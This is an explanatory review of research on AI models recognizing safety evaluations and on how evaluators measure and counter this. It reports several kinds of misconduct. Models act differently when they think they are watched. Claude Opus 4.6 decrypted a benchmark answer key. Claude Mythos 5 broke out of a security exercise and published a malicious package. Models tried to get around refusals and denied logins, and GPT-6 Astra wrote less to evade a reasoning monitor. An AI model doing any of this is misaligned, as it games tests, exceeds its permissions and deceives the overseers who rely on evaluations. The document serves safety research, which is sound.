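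Asking the model has two problems that even a perfect correction would not fix. First, the question raises the possibility of a test. In the experiment with six judges, the answer for real coding sessions was "evaluation" about half the time. AUROC is unaffected if the question inflates the scores of both kinds of transcript equally, but the question may inflate the scores of ambiguous transcripts more. Second, a model could lie. Li and colleagues did not test whether the answers were honest. They treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked, but the results would be too low for a model that hides what it can do.

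### Reading the written reasoning

Researchers can search a model's reasoning and answers for verbalized awareness, meaning unprompted statements that it is being tested. Another AI model usually does this search, and people check some of the passages it flags. In one series of tests cited by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed.

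How often a model mentions that it may be in a test depends partly on how much it writes. In the UK AISI case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned before acting and in 26.5 percent when it did not. For a prerelease version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1 and 12.7 percent.

The measured rate of test recognition also depends on which versions of a conversation researchers count. In Petri, the model running the test can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, and it often does so after the tested model has mentioned an evaluation. Counting only the final version misses that remark, while counting every version gives tests with many attempts more chances to produce one. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the final version, any version and the average.

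A more serious problem is that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The clearest evidence comes from UK AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published and Donnelly and colleagues summarize. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 percent to 2.3 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests, even though it identified them more than three times as often when asked.

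The newer model's higher detection rate probably reflects, at least partly, a better ability to tell tests from real use, and not just a greater tendency to answer "test" whatever it is shown. Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC of the 12 models in EvalDetectBench, and AUROC takes false alarms into account.

Low rates of verbalized awareness may become harder to interpret as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The company also tracks "verbalized metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This category is broader than evaluation awareness because a model could also reason about monitoring during real use.

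### Reading the internal activity

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for test recognition in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. A language model passes text through layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded these numbers for 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair indicated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

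The researchers subtracted the second list from the first and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity that runs from "evaluator" toward "real user". If a(x) is the activity for a prompt x, and v is this direction scaled to a length of 1, the prompt's score is

s(x) = a(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If a layer had only two numbers, they might be (3, 1) for the real-user prompt and (1, 1) for the evaluator prompt. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). A new prompt with activity (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, and another with (1.2, 0) scores 1.2. The probe rates the second as more test-like because its score is lower.

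Heidari and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models, using real conversations from WildChat and questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, the probe for the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, though probes at several other layers did worse than chance. Random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way. But the two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, so the probe may partly be detecting those differences rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

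The same models hardly ever mentioned a test, with between 93.9 and 99.8 percent of each model's outputs showing no stated awareness of one. The probe's scores also barely matched the statements prompt by prompt, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer. This is weaker evidence of a disagreement than it seems, because the probe has little to predict when nearly all the outputs score zero. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the models' activity toward the "evaluator" end while they were writing, and the models mentioned tests more often. The direction therefore has some connection with recognition, though it predicts individual cases poorly.

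To check a probe properly, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognized as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem by building a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have the property being studied. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that print a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. The researchers then used ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool to predict from the model's internal activity whether the sign would appear, but none did so reliably.

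This was meant to be an easy case, so the result is a setback for the idea that internal readings can reveal unspoken recognition. However, the sign is an imperfect measure of whether the model recognizes a test. It appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU questions when the researchers told the model that it belonged to the invented family, but in only 0.2 percent of the staged scenarios about misbehaving agents. The original Qwen model had mentioned an intention to evaluate in 13.5 percent of those scenarios. The sign seems to mark exam questions much better than it marks staged situations, which are what safety evaluators mostly worry about.

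### The newest models

Anthropic's recent reports combine the last two methods. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be told apart from real use by the model's internal activity. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, the company described significant rates of evaluation awareness, which was "not always verbalized".

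*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appears to have influenced something Mythos 5.2 did in 43 percent of its test transcripts. This is the most recent Claude figure, and it compares with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. For each transcript, an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that score 6 or more. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

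The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. The Gemini figure below is from EvalDetectBench and concerns an older model.

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | Separating test from deployment transcripts when asked | AUROC of 0.87 |
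| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Share of Apollo's samples showing awareness, at high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Share of test transcripts in which internal activity linked awareness to an action | 43% |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the three models, because an AUROC of 0.87 is not a rate of 87 percent, and the two percentages come from different tests with different definitions. The rise among the Claude models is more informative because Anthropic reports it on a single scale, although cheema criticizes the system card for confusing wording and incomplete results. Anthropic's definition leaves out tests that a model recognized without acting on that recognition, so Mythos 5.2 probably recognized tests more often than the 43 percent figure indicates. The figure may still be too high as a measure of how often recognition affected the model's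 behavior, because an AI system made that judgment by reading internal activity, and the experiment with the section sign shows how unreliable such readings can be.

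## How AI behavior changes when a test is recognized

When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of UK AISI's evaluations as tests, but that figure alone does not show that the results were wrong. Recognizing a test makes its result misleading only if it also changes how the model acts.

Discussions of evaluation awareness often treat recognizing a test and reacting to it as one thing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as models recognizing an evaluation "and altering their behaviour as a result." In June 2026, The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported results from Neo Research, which had tested several models with staged threats to their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for evaluation awareness, GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 percent. According to the article, a model scores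 when it recognizes the scenario and adjusts its responses. A model that recognized every test but never changed its behavior would therefore score zero, the same as a model that recognized none.

### Learning the material, noticing the test and reacting to it

A model may have learned test material in training, such as published questions and answers or descriptions of how evaluators design tests, much as a pilot may have heard about a scenario from a colleague. Such a model may score well without recognizing that it is being tested. Another model may notice the test and act as it would have anyway, in which case the result is still a fair guide to deployment, or it may act differently because it noticed.

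Researchers can separate these cases by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned test material | Write new items of equal difficulty, or train two copies, one without the material | The score falls on the new items, or differs between the copies |
| The model notices but acts the same | Raise or lower recognition while keeping the task the same | Recognition changes but conduct does not |
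| The model acts differently because it noticed | The same | Recognition and conduct both change |

A model can draw on learned material and react to the test in the same run. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Coleman on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. In a few cases, after ordinary searching failed, the model concluded that it was being evaluated, worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice and tried another 16 times in 1,266 problems. The model could hardly have identified BrowseComp without some knowledge of benchmarks, and it had no reason to look for a key until it recognized the test.

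A simple formula shows how recognition and reaction together distort a result. Let p be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes a test, and q the share of deployment runs in which it suspects one. Let d be the change in the rate of good conduct that this suspicion causes. If nothing else differs between testing and deployment, the test overstates good conduct by

(p − q) × d

Suppose a model suspects a test in 50 percent of test runs and 10 percent of deployment runs, and suspicion raises its rate of good conduct by 20 percentage points. The test result is then 8 points higher than the rate in deployment. If suspicion lowers the rate by 20 points, the result is 8 points too low. If suspicion has no effect, the result is accurate however often the model recognizes the test.

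Researchers know much more about p than about d. Li and colleagues excluded the tendency to act on recognition from EvalDetectBench because methods for measuring it are at an early stage.

### Why stated awareness and good conduct go together

The easiest way to estimate d is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Data from Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, show why this comparison can go wrong. They gave three open-weight models 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, such as one for a social media post with false claims about vaccines. One request in each pair named a plausible website and the other an obviously made-up one. An AI judge then picked out passages of reasoning that mentioned an evaluation and passages that treated the request as real.

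QwQ-32B carried out the request in 16.4 percent of cases with a passage about evaluation and 38.8 percent of cases without one. The rates were 14.5 and 46.1 percent for Qwen3-32B, and 30.4 and 43.4 percent for Distill-Qwen-32B. Awareness of being evaluated seems to have made all three models safer.

Abdelnabi and Salem instead attribute the gap to the requests. They believe the requests that prompted no talk of evaluation were less harmful, so the models were more willing to help. When they later raised or lowered the models' awareness artificially, the judge recorded no significant change in how often the models carried out requests of this kind. An effect could still exist, because the judge may have been too crude to detect partial compliance, but the original gap is poor evidence for it.

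Such a gap can arise even if recognizing a test has no effect on behavior. Suppose a model faces 500 obvious scenarios and 500 subtle ones. It behaves well in 95 percent of the obvious ones and 70 percent of the subtle ones, whether or not it mentions a test. It mentions a test in 60 percent of the obvious scenarios and 10 percent of the subtle ones.

| | Runs that mention a test | Runs that do not |
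|---|---|---|
| Obvious scenarios | 300 runs, 95% good conduct | 200 runs, 95% good conduct |
| Subtle scenarios | 50 runs, 70% | 450 runs, 70% |
| All scenarios | 350 runs, 91% | 650 runs, 78% |

The 13-point difference in the last row comes entirely from the mix of scenarios. Refusing can also lead a model to mention a test, since it may bring one up while explaining its refusal. In one passage the judge flagged, the model wrote that the user might be testing its compliance and that it should stay firm.

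Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. Sonnet 5 also mentioned evaluations more often, so the improvement may be real, or the model may have recognized more of the tests and behaved better in them. Li and colleagues report that stated awareness rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so any improvement in its test results during that time has the same two possible explanations.

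### Adding and removing statements about a test

Researchers can edit a model's reasoning to learn whether a statement about a test affects its behavior. They delete or insert a passage about evaluation, then let the model continue from there. Because the task stays the same, any consistent change in behavior must come from the edit.

In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues studied training meant to stop models from secretly working against the people they serve. They found that editing models' awareness of being tested changed how often the models took covert actions. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that models behaved worse when researchers removed this awareness and better when they inserted it. Heidari and colleagues infer that some of the measured benefit of the anti-scheming training may have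 come from models recognizing the tests. Schoen and colleagues also saw stated awareness increase greatly after reinforcement learning aimed only at capability, so a developer can raise it without intending to.

The edits show that the text of the reasoning matters, but they do not fully isolate the effect of thinking about a test. A sentence about evaluation may also bring the rules the model is supposed to follow into its reasoning, so deleting that sentence may make the model less cautious.

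*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) examined newer open-weight models. According to Heidari and colleagues, models that mentioned evaluations more often tended to behave more safely in them, which is only a correlation. Aranguri and Bloom also found that stated awareness caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. This causal result is stronger evidence, though it covers one model and one benchmark.

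The same work compares two versions of OLMo, a family of models whose training is public. The comparison is unusually clean because, as Bharadwaj explains, OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think came from the same base model and training data, and the later version only had more reinforcement learning. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned evaluations. If a developer had compared the two on a safety test, some of the newer version's apparent progress could have come just from recognizing the test more often.

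Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a very different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). They compared answers that open-weight reasoning models produced without intervention, and also inserted text into the models' reasoning. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

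Both results could be right. Schoen and colleagues counted covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues looked at benchmark answers, and a model may have more reason to hide a forbidden action than to change an ordinary answer. The two studies also tested different models. If d varies this much between models and tasks, a developer cannot use a value from one study to correct the results of another.

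This kind of experiment can also show a small effect even when recognition matters a great deal. Researchers can delete what a model wrote about a test, but the model may still recognize the test from the prompt, and its behavior would then stay the same. In many cases, the model has written nothing about the test to delete. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 conference paper, found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed in staged scenarios with AI agents.

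### Changing a model's internal signals

Abdelnabi and Salem tried to get around this problem by changing the model itself. They first trained a linear probe to distinguish the internal activity behind passages about evaluation from the activity behind passages that treated the request as real. It was right 93 to 95 percent of the time. They then found the 800 rows of the model's weights that pointed most nearly in the probe's "aware" direction, and changed each one:

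new row = old row + α × m

Here m is the "aware" direction and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α makes the model reason more about tests, and a negative α less. On HarmBench, the set of harmful requests, QwQ-32B's output mentioned an evaluation in 22.9 percent of cases before the edits, in none after the negative edit and in 54.7 percent after the positive one.

To measure behavior, the researchers wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests that a model could carry out with a simple software tool. In a typical pair, one request was to forge an academic transcript from a real university such as Stanford, and the other was to forge one from "Test University." The table shows how often each model used the tool.

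| Model | University | Awareness lowered | No edit | Awareness raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| | Fictional | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| | Fictional | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| | Fictional | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

Greater awareness of being tested made QwQ-32B and Distill-Qwen-32B more willing to forge documents, so a test they recognize would make them look more dangerous than they are. But Qwen3-32B became about twice as willing when Abdelnabi and Salem lowered its awareness, so a test it recognizes would make it look safer than it is. The researchers conclude that thinking about a test had been suppressing its harmful actions.

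The evidence for Qwen3-32B is less clear than it looks, because both positive and negative edits made the model at least slightly more willing to comply. The increase from 20.1 to 22.2 percent is only about three requests and could be chance. But the negative edits could be up to five times as strong as the positive ones, and a strong edit may weaken a model's refusals for reasons unrelated to tests. Random edits of the same size would be a useful comparison. The researchers also counted any non-empty tool call as compliance, even if the model had filled in the form with a harmless sample.

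The edits also changed two kinds of thought at once. Raising QwQ-32B's awareness on the original requests made it recognize an evaluation more often, but also increased the share of cases in which it treated the scenario as hypothetical, from 32.0 to 71.2 percent. A model has a reason to refuse if it thinks somebody is grading the answer, but a reason to comply if it thinks the university does not exist. If models weigh these thoughts differently, the same edit could make one model safer and another less safe.

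Li and colleagues list Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 among several works in which changing such signals altered safety-relevant behavior. The effect is therefore not limited to small open-weight models. The 43 percent figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is weaker evidence of causation, because Anthropic did not obtain it by changing the model's awareness.

### Knowledge of evaluations and unstated reactions

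Training can change test results even if a model never mentions a test. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents describing how evaluations work. Heidari and colleagues report that these models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without saying they were being tested. Knowing what kind of thing evaluators look for was apparently enough to change the scores, and the documents did not have to contain the answers.

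This has at least two possible explanations. The models may have recognized the benchmarks without saying so and behaved better for that reason. Or the documents, which describe what counts as safe behavior in a test, may have taught the models to be more careful everywhere, in which case the higher scores would be accurate. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same models requests that look like ordinary use. If they were no safer on those requests than models without the extra training, they were probably reacting to the tests.

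Developers may find this hard to avoid because research papers, news reports and system cards describe how evaluators test models, and much of that text is public.

Donnelly and colleagues' model, which marks suspected tests with a section sign, shows that a model can react to a test without explaining why. On HarmBench, the sign appeared in 5.0 percent of answers. The share rose to 94.3 percent when a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) stated that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt stated that it was not. The requests were the same each time, so the difference must have come from what the model was told about the setting. In the staged scenarios with misbehaving agents, however, the share stayed below 1 percent even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation.

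The experiment shows how hard it would be to detect a model that reacts to a test without saying so. Just before the model began to reason, even the best tool for reading its internal activity had a median AUROC of only 0.72 across four sets of prompts, too low to tell which individual results to distrust. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary models react this way, because printing a sign is harmless and the researchers had trained the model to do it.

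### Worse conduct in a scene taken for fiction

A model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing is at stake. Without any edits, QwQ-32B forged transcripts from fictional universities in 69.7 percent of cases and from real ones in 36.2 percent. Some of this difference is reasonable because a transcript from "Test University" would not deceive anyone, but the behavior is dangerous if the model is wrong about what is fictional.

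In September 2026, Anthropic examined several security exercises in which a Claude model was asked to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and in four incidents the models broke into real systems.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository, where fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning contained repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these largely at face value, but later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed.

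The model could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool separately, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. It was also somewhat more candid when it thought nobody was reading. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of answers, but in 27 percent when it was promised that the answer would be a private note.

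Anthropic then replayed the incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11 percent of replays, and stronger signs of a real network raised that to about 88 percent. But it went outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays either way, so its statements about the simulation seem to have had little influence on its actions. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

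An unreleased research model in another incident responded much more strongly than Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model recognized the name of a real company, and inserted different statements into its reasoning. The model backed off in every replay when the inserted statement was that the target was real, in 14 percent when it was neutral, and in none when it was that the target was simulated. Some of the difference from Mythos 5 may come from the method, because a flat statement in the model's own reasoning is a stronger intervention than a few extra clues in a tool's output.

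Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real only lowered the share of replays in which the model continued from 69 to 67 percent. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23 percent, and in most of those cases the model only read information. An evaluator who asked only whether Opus 4.7 thought the scene was real would have missed why it continued.

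To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way. The two newer models reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do serious harm when they reached it.

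This is again a correlation between what a model says and what it does, so it doesn't establish that the newer models would behave well whenever they thought a situation was real. The replays of Mythos 5 show that a model can talk about a simulation without that talk causing its actions. The automated system running the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised all three rates.

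In these tests, the models were right that the scene was simulated. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are also simulations, and the company suspects this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. It found a few training runs, about 0.025 percent of the total, in which Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying the setting was simulated. Most were computer tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution impossible. These actions did no damage because the websites were fake, but the same assumption was wrong when an exercise had a working internet connection.

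## How AI evaluators respond, compared with flight examiners

AI evaluators have responded in six main ways to models that recognize tests. They make tests more realistic, rebuild them from real conversations, suppress the model's internal signals that it is being tested, keep tests unpublished, monitor real use, and report how often a model seemed to recognize the test. By late 2026, developers were combining several of these methods for a single release.

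Most of these responses resemble something flight or nuclear examiners already do. The AI papers and system cards do not compare their methods with flight checks, so the pairings below are inferences from how the methods work. Abdelnabi and Salem's paper on test awareness comes close, since it also circulated under the title *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which refers to people's tendency to change their behavior when they are observed.

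### More realistic tests

In its 2026 case study, UK AISI tried to remove the cues in a test's surroundings, much as an LOE replaces separate maneuvers with a complete flight. Souly and colleagues inspected the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long tasks. In their tests, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research.

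Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the more realistic version less test-like than standard Petri 74 percent of the time. The institute found no sabotage by Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or a prerelease version of Claude Opus 4.5. An AI judge flagged a few runs, but all the ones people reviewed were false alarms.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research during the tests. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the institute's own staff, once when a researcher wanted help formatting the descriptions of these scenarios. These two cases are weak evidence that the refusals in the tests were not just a reaction to being tested, though they are too few to validate the tests.

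The main weakness is that the sabotage scenarios still looked like tests to the models. The tests could also miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very unlikely to be caught. Because Petri can retry a conversation, it may settle on a version in which the tested model has recognized the test but Petri has failed to detect this. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor with current models.

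### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

Evaluators can also build tests from real conversations instead of imitating them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a user's conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders then count various kinds of misbehavior in the replies to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast.

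AQP airlines do something similar when they base scenarios on problems their own pilots reported. The parallel would be closer if an airline could put a new crew into the middle of a recorded flight.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the rebuilt conversations, along with real conversations and ordinary tests, to find out whether the rebuilt ones looked like tests. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any mention of how it would be graded or monitored.

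| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Rebuilt conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| OpenAI's private question-answering test | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| OpenAI's private coding test | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

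GPT-5.2 classified rebuilt and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate. The result is good but unsurprising, because the users' messages were real and only the last reply was new. When judging ordinary tests, the model relied largely on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half across several GPT-5 releases. Their method correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that earlier models had handled badly, were right in seven. However, the method's forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

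The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and they say changes in what users asked mattered less.

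Conversations are harder to rebuild when the model works as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' replies. In a trial with coding sessions from its own staff, a judge compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool replies.

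OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect a general tendency to mention tests more often. Still, the near-perfect match for GPT-5.2 in chat may not hold for a newer model using tools.

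Another weakness is that earlier replies in a rebuilt conversation come from a different model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages and found that the original model's identity still explained 8.4 to 11.3 percent of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed. Replacing more messages did not steadily reduce the effect. This is probably a smaller problem for OpenAI, which continues conversations from its own recent models, than for outside researchers who use public collections.

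Outsiders can still learn something this way. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, which contains conversations with much older models. Their predictions of which of two newer models would misbehave less were correct in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The method is likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one. Ordinary line checks have the same limitation.

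### Suppressing the signal of being tested

Researchers can leave the test as it is and change the model's internal activity so that the model treats the test more like real use. They find a direction in that activity associated with being tested, as described earlier for linear probes, and subtract it while the model works. The closest parallel in aviation is the Dutch stall experiment, but its researchers could change what pilots expected only by falsely telling them that the stall exercises were over.

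According to Li and colleagues, several groups, including Hua and colleagues (2025), have changed models' safety-relevant behavior by altering their internal signal that they are being tested. Anthropic has also tried this, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer audit conversations. According to a later account, the model had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate of such behavior rose to about 8 percent when the researchers subtracted the signal.

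This is strong evidence that the original score of zero was too low, but it does not show that the true rate in deployment was 8 percent. That figure may be too low if the intervention removes only part of the model's recognition of the test, or too high if it weakens the model's caution in other ways.

Later work on open-weight models shows that the method is hard to control. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from the same prompts as Hua and colleagues and pushed models' activity toward the "real user" end, as an evaluator would want. This did not consistently make the models mention tests less often, because they had rarely mentioned tests to begin with. Strong pushes also made one model, Qwen3-32B, return empty answers.

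In two OLMo models, the direction barely changed after the first stage of fine-tuning, so a developer might be able to find it once and reuse it in later versions. The developer would still have to adjust how hard to push along it, because the effect of pushing grew with each stage.

### Unpublished tests

Keeping a test private stops a model from learning the answers in training, just as exam security at nuclear plants stops operators from learning them from colleagues. But secrecy does little to stop the model from recognizing that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified OpenAI's two private tests as evaluations about 99 percent of the time, almost as often as it did the public ones.

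Developers can also write new tests after they finish training a model. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with two tests of how models respond when something blocks their work. In one, a second AI model had just refused to allow a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, while Astra never did. In the other, the model met an obstacle such as a denied login. Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

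Astra cannot have trained on these tests, so memorization does not explain its better results. But it may have trained on similar tasks, and it may have recognized that it was being tested on whether it respects restrictions. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Monitoring real use

Developers also monitor models in deployment, the closest equivalent to LOSA and flight recorders in aviation. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use in which the model can operate tools. For use inside the company, the system can alert people who can stop the work. An AI monitor can read every session, while an airline's observers see only a small sample of flights.

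Monitoring can also supply material for better tests. After incidents with a model that worked on tasks for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. The company reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behavior in production. This is some of the most useful evidence that a test can predict real conduct, but OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and changed the model's training, so the evaluations may account for only part of the improvement.

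Incidents can reveal risks that test scores have missed. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity exercises, some of which had reached real systems.

Monitoring may detect harm only after it has begun, and it becomes less reliable if a model can control what the monitor sees. OpenAI instructed models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

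In one of OpenAI's evaluations, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. This resembles a crew that becomes more careful when a check pilot boards. Most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitors, so the evidence shows what Astra can do more clearly than what it tends to do in ordinary use.

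When a monitor flags nothing, the result is hard to interpret. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR says checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems and that ordinary pre-release tests cannot do it.

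### Reporting recognition beside the score

The simplest response is to publish a test's result along with how often the model seemed to recognize the test. The nearest nuclear counterpart is inspectors' check for leaked test content, in which they looked at whether crews' scores rose from week to week. OpenAI makes a similar connection when it suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated tests, which the model saw in training.

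Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why a model's rate of stated test awareness matters when interpreting its results. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent) compared with 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's rate of stated awareness was 41.1 percent at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

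Apollo had reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests but observed high levels of stated awareness of being tested, so it did not expect its tests to provide much evidence. Heidari and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, and they say the evaluator declined to give any assessment.

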